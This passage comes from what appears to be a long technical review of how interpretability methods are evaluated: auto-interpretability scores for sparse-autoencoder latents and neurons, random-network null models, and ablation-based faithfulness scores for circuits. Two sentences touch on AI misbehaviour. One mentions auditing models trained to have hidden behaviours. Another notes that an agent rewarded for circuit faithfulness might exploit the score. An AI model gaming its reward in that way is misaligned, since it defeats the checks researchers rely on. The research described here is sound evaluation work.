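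Their case against measurement error as the main explanation is less convincing. They argue that because the functional reproduces each metric exactly, the metrics must define different quantities instead of measuring one quantity with different errors. But a bad indicator, such as the number of rocks in a garden, also has an exact definition. We can't tell from the formula whether a metric has a different target or misses its target, because that depends on what its users meant to find out.

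Tomsett and colleagues' data suggest that both problems are real. AOPC with the average colour and AOPC with random colours test the same claim, that the network relied on the top-ranked pixels, and the choice between them doesn't matter to someone reading a saliency map. Their scores had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77 across images, clearly higher than the 0.00 to 0.34 between AOPC and the "faithfulness" metric, so a good part of the disagreement does seem to come from testing different claims. But the two versions of AOPC still ranked the saliency methods differently, even though they replace the same pixels in the same order, which makes agreement easy, and this difference is measurement error in the ordinary sense. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of a replacement value can fall on either side of their distinction, depending on the setting.

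The two problems need different remedies. Someone who publishes a faithfulness score should say which claim it tests and why that claim matters to the people who will read the explanation. They should do this before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer can pick whichever claim its explanations satisfy. Once the claim is fixed, disagreement between equally defensible settings counts against the metric, and so does a high score for an edge detector. For credit notices, lenders could test the choice of claim on an outcome that Congress cared about, by sending different applicants notices drawn up under different rules and counting how many in each group find a mistake in their records.

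## Automatic scores for the units inside a language model

A saliency map or a rationale explains one decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain the network itself, so they look for units inside it that do the same job on every input and try to label each one. Large language models have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the labels. They score each label by how well it predicts when the unit is active.

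### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called its activation. A neuron computes one number from this list. The neuron fires when that number is far from zero, and it adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to how strongly it fires.

An obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that make it fire. The results are often confusing because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of things. Anthropic (2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

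The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly at right angles. A network could give each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons, and the features would interfere only a little as long as few of them were present at once. In symbols, the activation x would be

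x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where the f's are the directions of m features, m is much larger than n, and most of the amounts a are zero for any one token.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to work backwards from x to the features. It has two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder turns x into a longer list h, whose entries are called latents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activity. In the basic design, training minimizes

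‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so most latents are zero for most tokens, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. A design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These SAEs turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, and in most of the tests about 160 latents are active at a time.

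The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If the activations have a variance of 100 and the average squared error is 29, the explained variance is 0.71. A high value shows that the latents preserve most of the information in x, but it doesn't show that they correspond to anything the model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time. Nobody would learn anything from this SAE, because it would just have a separate latent for every activation.

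### Describe, predict, score

Auto-interpretability scoring is meant to measure what reconstruction leaves out. A language model reads passages in which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A judge, also a language model, reads the description and predicts when the latent is active in other passages. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Researchers use three versions of the task.

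| Score | What the judge does with the description | How the result is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent is on each token | Correlation with the real activity |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the latent | Classification accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Looks at passages with some tokens marked, and says where the marks are on tokens that activate the latent | Classification accuracy |

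Simulation, the original method, came from a 2023 OpenAI project and takes a lot of compute. Detection takes little compute but is a fairly easy test. If a latent is active on the word "loan", the description "financial text" could be enough to pick out the right passages, although it would be a poor guide to which word matters. Fuzzing also tests whether the description identifies where in the passage the latent is active.

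A score also depends on the mix of passages in the test. Karvonen and colleagues use 14 passages per latent, four chosen because they activate it and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, provided the random passages don't activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages of each kind, so the same judge would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 0.8 is much less impressive on the first test than on the second. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen non-activating one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, whatever the mix.

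There is some evidence of convergent validity. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced detection and fuzzing, found in 2024 that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores and that the judges' verdicts correlate with people's. But these comparisons concern how well a description fits a latent's activity, so they are not evidence that the latent is a feature of the model.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

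In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responses" in its brain using the standard analysis methods of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Adebayo and colleagues had already shown this for some saliency maps.

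In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on SAEs. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | All weights except the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output |
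| Re-randomized throughout | All weights |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but a token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

The re-randomized weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe the latents and judge the descriptions, then computed the AUROC for fuzzing. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Several reconstruction measures were also far closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the control.

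A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its latents are probably easy to describe because of structure in the text itself. The word "loan" enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers scramble that vector in a consistent way, so an SAE can still find a latent for it. In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector for a latent to match. For a single layer, if the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list with few nonzero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W × noise, which is again a combination of a few directions plus noise. Heap and colleagues also found signs, in small artificial examples, that random networks make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect explains the scores.

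To check whether the latents in random networks are simpler, Heap and colleagues measured how each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "loan" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. The latents of trained and random networks therefore differed in a way that the auto-interpretability score did not detect.

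Entropy can't replace the score, however, because it was consistently high in the noise control, where latents respond to many tokens for no reason. A latent that is both easy to describe and active on many tokens is better evidence of something learned than a latent with only one of these properties.

The paper's title overstates its results. In small networks such as the 70-million-weight Pythia, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Anthropic had also found in 2023 that the scores distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. But the gap narrowed as the networks grew, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the score on large models. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models. They found that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found something, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

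### Scores that use known concepts

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other scores. Their benchmark, SAEBench, has eight metrics, several of which use labelled data to test whether latents correspond to concepts people chose in advance.

Sparse probing asks whether a single latent, or a handful, is enough to classify texts by a concept such as sentiment or profession. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it confuses profession with gender. The researchers switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

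SCR = (accuracy afterwards − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If switching off 20 latents raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80, and a classifier trained directly on profession reached 0.95, the score would be 0.57. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. Researchers switch off the latents for one class, and the score is the fall in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average fall for the other classifiers.

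In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same network before it had learned anything.

| Metric | Which SAEs scored higher |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Those on the trained network, clearly |
| SCR | Those on the trained network, clearly |
| Auto-interpretability (detection) | Those on the trained network, slightly |
| TPP | Those on the random network |

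The supervised metrics for probing and SCR pass the test that auto-interpretability nearly fails, but part of the difference may have little to do with the SAEs. Probes that Karvonen and colleagues trained directly on the networks' activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. The trained network contains more information about the concepts, so any reasonable method of extracting it would score higher there.

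TPP wrongly ranks the random network above the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a fault in the metric, because it was designed to compare SAEs on the same network, and the classifiers for the random network start from a much lower accuracy. The caution is fair, but the lower starting accuracy doesn't obviously explain the result, since a classifier that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. TPP may also give high scores to latents for single words. If "teeth" occurs mainly in dentists' biographies and "buildings" in architects', switching off the latent for "teeth" will lower the accuracy of only the dentist classifier. Heap and colleagues found latents like these in random networks, but nobody seems to have tested whether they explain the ranking.

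The metrics also conflict when SAEs are compared on a single trained network. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs. As they increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, auto-interpretability and reconstruction generally improved, but SCR scores got worse for most designs. They suspect that large SAEs split concepts, so that a latent for dogs might become separate latents for poodles, terriers and so on. Each is easier to describe, but switching off one no longer removes "dog". A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the eight metrics, although its reconstructions were slightly worse.

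"SAE quality" looks like a total of components that need not rise together, which is called "formative" in discussions of job satisfaction and bug-finding tools. Karvonen and colleagues therefore choose not to combine their metrics into one score.

### A test with known features

Researchers could check an SAE's latents directly if they knew the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some latent's direction was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

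In the more realistic version, some features occurred far more often than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, which applies its limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of about 0.67.

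An SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features, because many combinations of directions add up to the same point. Going north and then east can lead to the same place as going north-east, so reaching that place doesn't show which directions were originally used to define it. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, a huge number of such combinations are possible. TopK recovered the true features almost perfectly in the simple case, so the other designs' failure to do so can't be explained by the task being impossible.

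This is strong evidence that a given level of explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery. It is less clear whether explained variance can at least rank SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, at two levels of sparsity. Ranking these eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by the average similarity between true and learned features, except that one adjacent pair is swapped. BatchTopK, for example, had an explained variance of 0.80 and an average similarity of 0.32, against 0.90 and 0.64 for TopK. So explained variance worked as an ordinal indicator there, although a value of 0.80 suggests much better recovery than BatchTopK achieved. In the earlier test it could not rank the designs, because they tied.

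### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built a different null model from Heap's, keeping the trained network but making parts of the SAE random. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. In a frozen-encoder SAE, each latent responds to a random pattern, and training can adjust only its threshold and the decoder. In a soft-frozen SAE, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.

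In the results they emphasize, these baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The editing test, RAVEL, copies selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.

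No single baseline achieved all of these figures. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only about 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. Across all comparisons, with three training runs per SAE, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 cases on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baselines come close to trained SAEs, but Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they say the baselines "match" them.

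The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value equals 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If training points the new part at a real feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close matches but not substantial learning.

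They repeated the test with tighter limits. The table gives results for BatchTopK, with the size of the new part calculated as above.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest new part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
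| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing scores change little between the 0.80 and 0.95 settings. But the editing score drops from 0.68 to 0.56 when the decoder is fully frozen, and explained variance drops even more. Small movements of the decoder evidently affect both scores substantially, so the soft-frozen results are weak evidence that editing scores are insensitive to learning.

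The probing column supports Korznikov and colleagues' case much better. A completely frozen decoder scores about the same as the soft-frozen ones and only 0.05 below a fully trained one. They explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. When the probe could use five latents instead of one, the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE grew to 0.05–0.08.

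Another problem with the editing score is that an edit that changes nothing averages about 0.5, because it fails at every intended change but leaves all other facts alone. In a test on the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE learned nothing, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.49 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.53. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. When a null model ties with a trained SAE in these settings, the tie shows only that the trained SAE was hardly doing anything either.

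Auto-interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still be trained when the decoder is frozen, so the high scores of these SAEs don't show that random units are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is the better null model here. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the average was at most about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for full training. In this comparison, the auto-interpretability score did separate learned latents from random ones.

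### Describable units and recovered features

The two null models test different claims. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on a random network, which tests whether a high score implies that the network has learned something. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the SAE random, which tests whether a high score implies that the SAE has learned something. Auto-interpretability does badly on Heap's test and better on the fairest version of Korznikov's.

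This pattern makes sense if the score measures how describable a unit is, meaning how well a short text predicts its activity. A latent that is active only on "loan" is describable whether the network is random or trained. Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether variation in describability causes variation in the score. It does, because the procedure tests a description and counts the mistakes. Ordinary sources of error remain, such as a weak judge or easy test passages, but it is reasonable to treat the score as a measure of describability.

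Describability is only a proxy for a different attribute, recovery of the model's own features. A unit can be describable because of the text alone, as in Heap's random networks. Conversely, a model might rely on a statistical pattern for which people have no short description. SAEs also have a problem with comparability, which Regnault looked for in thermometers. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If two SAEs both get high scores but contain different latents, it is hard to argue that each has found the model's features.

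Better tests of recovery need either known features or evidence that the model uses the unit. Board games provide known features, because the position of every piece is known. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. They doubt that this result carries over to language, where meaningful concepts such as "serendipitous" are already rare in the input, so even a random network passes on sparse structure that matches them.

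### Do most neurons have one main job?

Researchers built SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. His Goodfire colleagues and two researchers at Anthropic published supporting studies in November, but each group measured something different.

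| Study | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | How many jobs each "pole" of a neuron has, in the model Qwen3-32B | Roughly 90% have one main job |
| Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* | Whether a description lets a judge tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's activity at once | About 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |

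In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, 90% of poles had one job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats these as related offshoots, but a stricter auditor might count them as separate jobs. He notes that the number varies with the thresholds and advises against optimizing it or relying on it too heavily.

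Earlier figures were much lower. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, says it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the increase may come from better models and tools, as he says, but the definition of success has also changed. SAEBench applied the same auto-interpretability test to neurons and SAE latents, and the latents of Google's published SAEs scored significantly higher.

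Tigges and colleagues' 95% is a detection score. Detection is easy when the comparison is random text, because even a description as broad as "financial text" picks out passages about loans. Their simulation test is more demanding. They switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Latents for single words in a random network couldn't pass such a test, because a random network has no useful predictions to damage. The test therefore connects the description to something the model does, which ordinary auto-interpretability scoring does not do.

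They also found that a model can do without most neuron activity at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with measurements of 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look cleaner by percentage, even though someone tracing a prediction neuron by neuron would have many more neurons to examine.

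Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's activity instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to be two unrelated topics, but it has the same output for both. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. If this is common, a description can predict a neuron's firing accurately and still omit what the neuron contributes, so input-based and output-based scores need not agree. The 1% therefore can't be treated as a second estimate of the quantity in Cammarata's figure.

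These percentages don't measure how much of a model people understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top-tier model, according to Newsroom America's 2026 report on Cammarata's essay. He could be right even if every neuron had a good label, because labeling neurons doesn't explain how thousands of them work together to produce one answer.

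Researchers can test whether units are useful in practice without settling what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. These results are evidence that the labels on selected neurons have predictive validity. They would be more informative if researchers also reported whether neurons with higher auto-interpretability scores make better detectors.

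## Faithfulness scores for circuits inside a network

To explain how the units inside a network work together, researchers look for circuits, parts of the network that they claim carry out a particular task. They usually test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing some of the network's internal activity with other values to see how the output changes. If the network still does the task after they ablate everything outside the circuit, they call the circuit faithful.

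### The indirect-object task

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Their circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information between word positions.

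Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating the heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but loses information about which name occurs twice.

GPT-2 gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the faithfulness score is

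faithfulness = (logit difference after the ablation / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 4 in the full model, and by 3 when everything outside the circuit is ablated, the score is 75%. A negative score means the circuit gives "John" the higher logit. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit then favors "Mary" by more than the full model does. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%.

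### Six choices in one ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone measuring a circuit's faithfulness has to make.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads or single neurons |
| What to cut | A component's whole output (a node), its connection to one later component (an edge), or a whole path from input to output |
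| Replacement | Zero, random noise, an average over many prompts, or the activity from one other prompt ("resampling") |
| Word positions | Every position, or only those where the circuit is not supposed to act |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore normal activity in a run on an altered prompt |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that each had used a different combination.

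The score for the indirect-object circuit depended heavily on these choices. It rose substantially when Miller and colleagues cut edges instead of nodes. It fell when they replaced the averages with resampled activity and when they ablated at every word position. Across combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Averaging over more sentences also raised the score.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit specified as a set of edges at particular word positions should be tested by cutting edges at those positions. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit that way but tested it by cutting nodes. The test that matched their hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit clearly overshot the model. The choice of replacement value, however, often has no obviously correct answer.

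### Averages that hide mismatches

The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the ratios instead, and on a few individual prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

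Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. If the full model scores the right name only 0.01 higher than the wrong one and the circuit scores it 1 higher, the ratio is 10,000%, although the two margins differ by less than 1. In their tests on GPT-2 small and another small model, the worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the full model scored the right and wrong answers almost equally, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The pattern persisted when Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so it doesn't arise just because one circuit serves many prompts.

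This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't justify relying on the ratio of averages. In the example with two prompts, the circuit is wrong by 1 on each, and the ratio of averages is 100% only because the errors cancel. The average size of the error is 1, or 40% of the model's average logit difference. Tiny denominators on single prompts don't distort this figure, and researchers could easily report it next to the usual score.

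### A circuit that researchers built themselves

Miller and colleagues also used networks whose workings they knew. These came from Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One network reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

One edge in this network runs from the input to an attention head, and the network uses it only for the position of each character. Replacing the activity on this edge with zeros destroys that information, so the edge has to be part of the circuit. Resampling, which replaces the activity with that from another string, preserves the information because the third character is in third position in every string, so the edge can be left out.

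This explained why three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail. An earlier paper had tested them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and they seemed to miss parts of it. But the methods used resampling or an approximation of it. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the methods with the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

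In GPT-2, too, the choice of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that work this out. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both tasks are reasonable to study.

### Picking the better of two circuits

Researchers have since tried to make scores more comparable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) provides standard tasks for assessing circuits. A shared benchmark gives scores what Kitchenham and colleagues called protocol validity, because everyone measures in the same way, but that method could still rank circuits incorrectly.

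Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often each gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, or, for one task, how often each gave the correct answer. They then checked whether the faithfulness score rated the circuit that did worse on this test as more faithful. Their main score was based on KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The table shows how often this score rated the worse circuit higher, for circuits found by four automatic methods.

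| Replacement used for the score | Four tasks in trained language models | Ten tasks in small networks with known circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

On the trained language models, the score with zero ablation was only slightly better than chance, since a coin toss would be wrong about half the time.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that put the pair in the right order, and it also worked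 on new prompts. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would also help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

Context distortion can also affect Geng and colleagues' standard for the "better" circuit, because they measured agreement with the full model while replacing everything outside the circuit with resampled activity. The figures for averages and zeros therefore show that these ablations often disagree with resampling, but not which of them is right. In the resampling row, the score and the standard use the same ablation, so the disagreement must have other causes, such as the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing answers. Some of it may also be noise. Among the circuits from automatic methods for the trained models, following the score reduced agreement by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and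 one point is a single prompt out of 100. But among the circuits they made by editing known ones, 333 of the 2,879 errors under resampling in the trained models reduced agreement by at least five points.

Other researchers compare circuits with null models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all 100 of its random sets. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to find circuits, uses a similar check because an agent rewarded for faithfulness might find a circuit that merely exploits the score.

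Data from Geng and colleagues suggest that a circuit can easily score higher than random sets of edges. They replaced some of the 963 edges in the indirect-object circuit with edges from outside it, then measured its agreement with the full model again.

| Edges swapped | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| One | 99.0% |
| 5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 53.0% |
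| 75% | 47.7% |

A circuit with a fifth of its edges wrong still does much better than one with three quarters wrong, so it would probably also beat a random set of edges. Beating a random set shows that a circuit contains something relevant to the task, but many of its edges could be wrong. Comparing the circuit with versions that have 5% or 10% of their edges swapped would be a harder test.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

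More than one circuit may get a perfect faithfulness score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

In one experiment, researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

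The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logical steps, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that might implement each one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

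Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so it provides little information for ruling out explanations. Real language tasks have far more inputs, but they also involve models with far more components. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This result suggests that the problem persists with more varied data, but doesn't show how serious the problem is in language models.

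To match an algorithm to a network, researchers use a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. They can test the map by copying activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, nearly any network can be matched to any algorithm. The paper also gives evidence that such a match may be possible even for a network that can't do the task. If a method finds the algorithm in this null model, the algorithm is presumably in the map rather than the network. Simple linear maps did better, because they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network.

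Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. This works if the explanations make the same predictions, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they don't. Suppose all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be detecting doctors or men, and no test on similar data can distinguish the two. The difference matters to anyone checking for bias, who could find out which it is by testing the model on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

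Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depend on how a task is worded. They had GPT-2 small choose between singular and plural verbs in 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, overlapping a lot within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. At the least, a faithfulness score applies only to the kinds of sentence tested. The indirect-object score, for example, comes from 15 templates.

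### Five dimensions instead of one score

Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate interpretability methods on five dimensions and to report all of them, including unfavourable results.

| Dimension | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores of components match the effects of ablating them? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? |
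| Stability | Do other random seeds, settings and wordings give the same result? |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model or correct its errors? |

Wang and colleagues' "faithfulness" corresponds to what this report calls sufficiency, which is part of causal validity. "Attribution faithfulness" refers to something else, so readers can't tell from the word "faithfulness" alone which quantity a paper reports.

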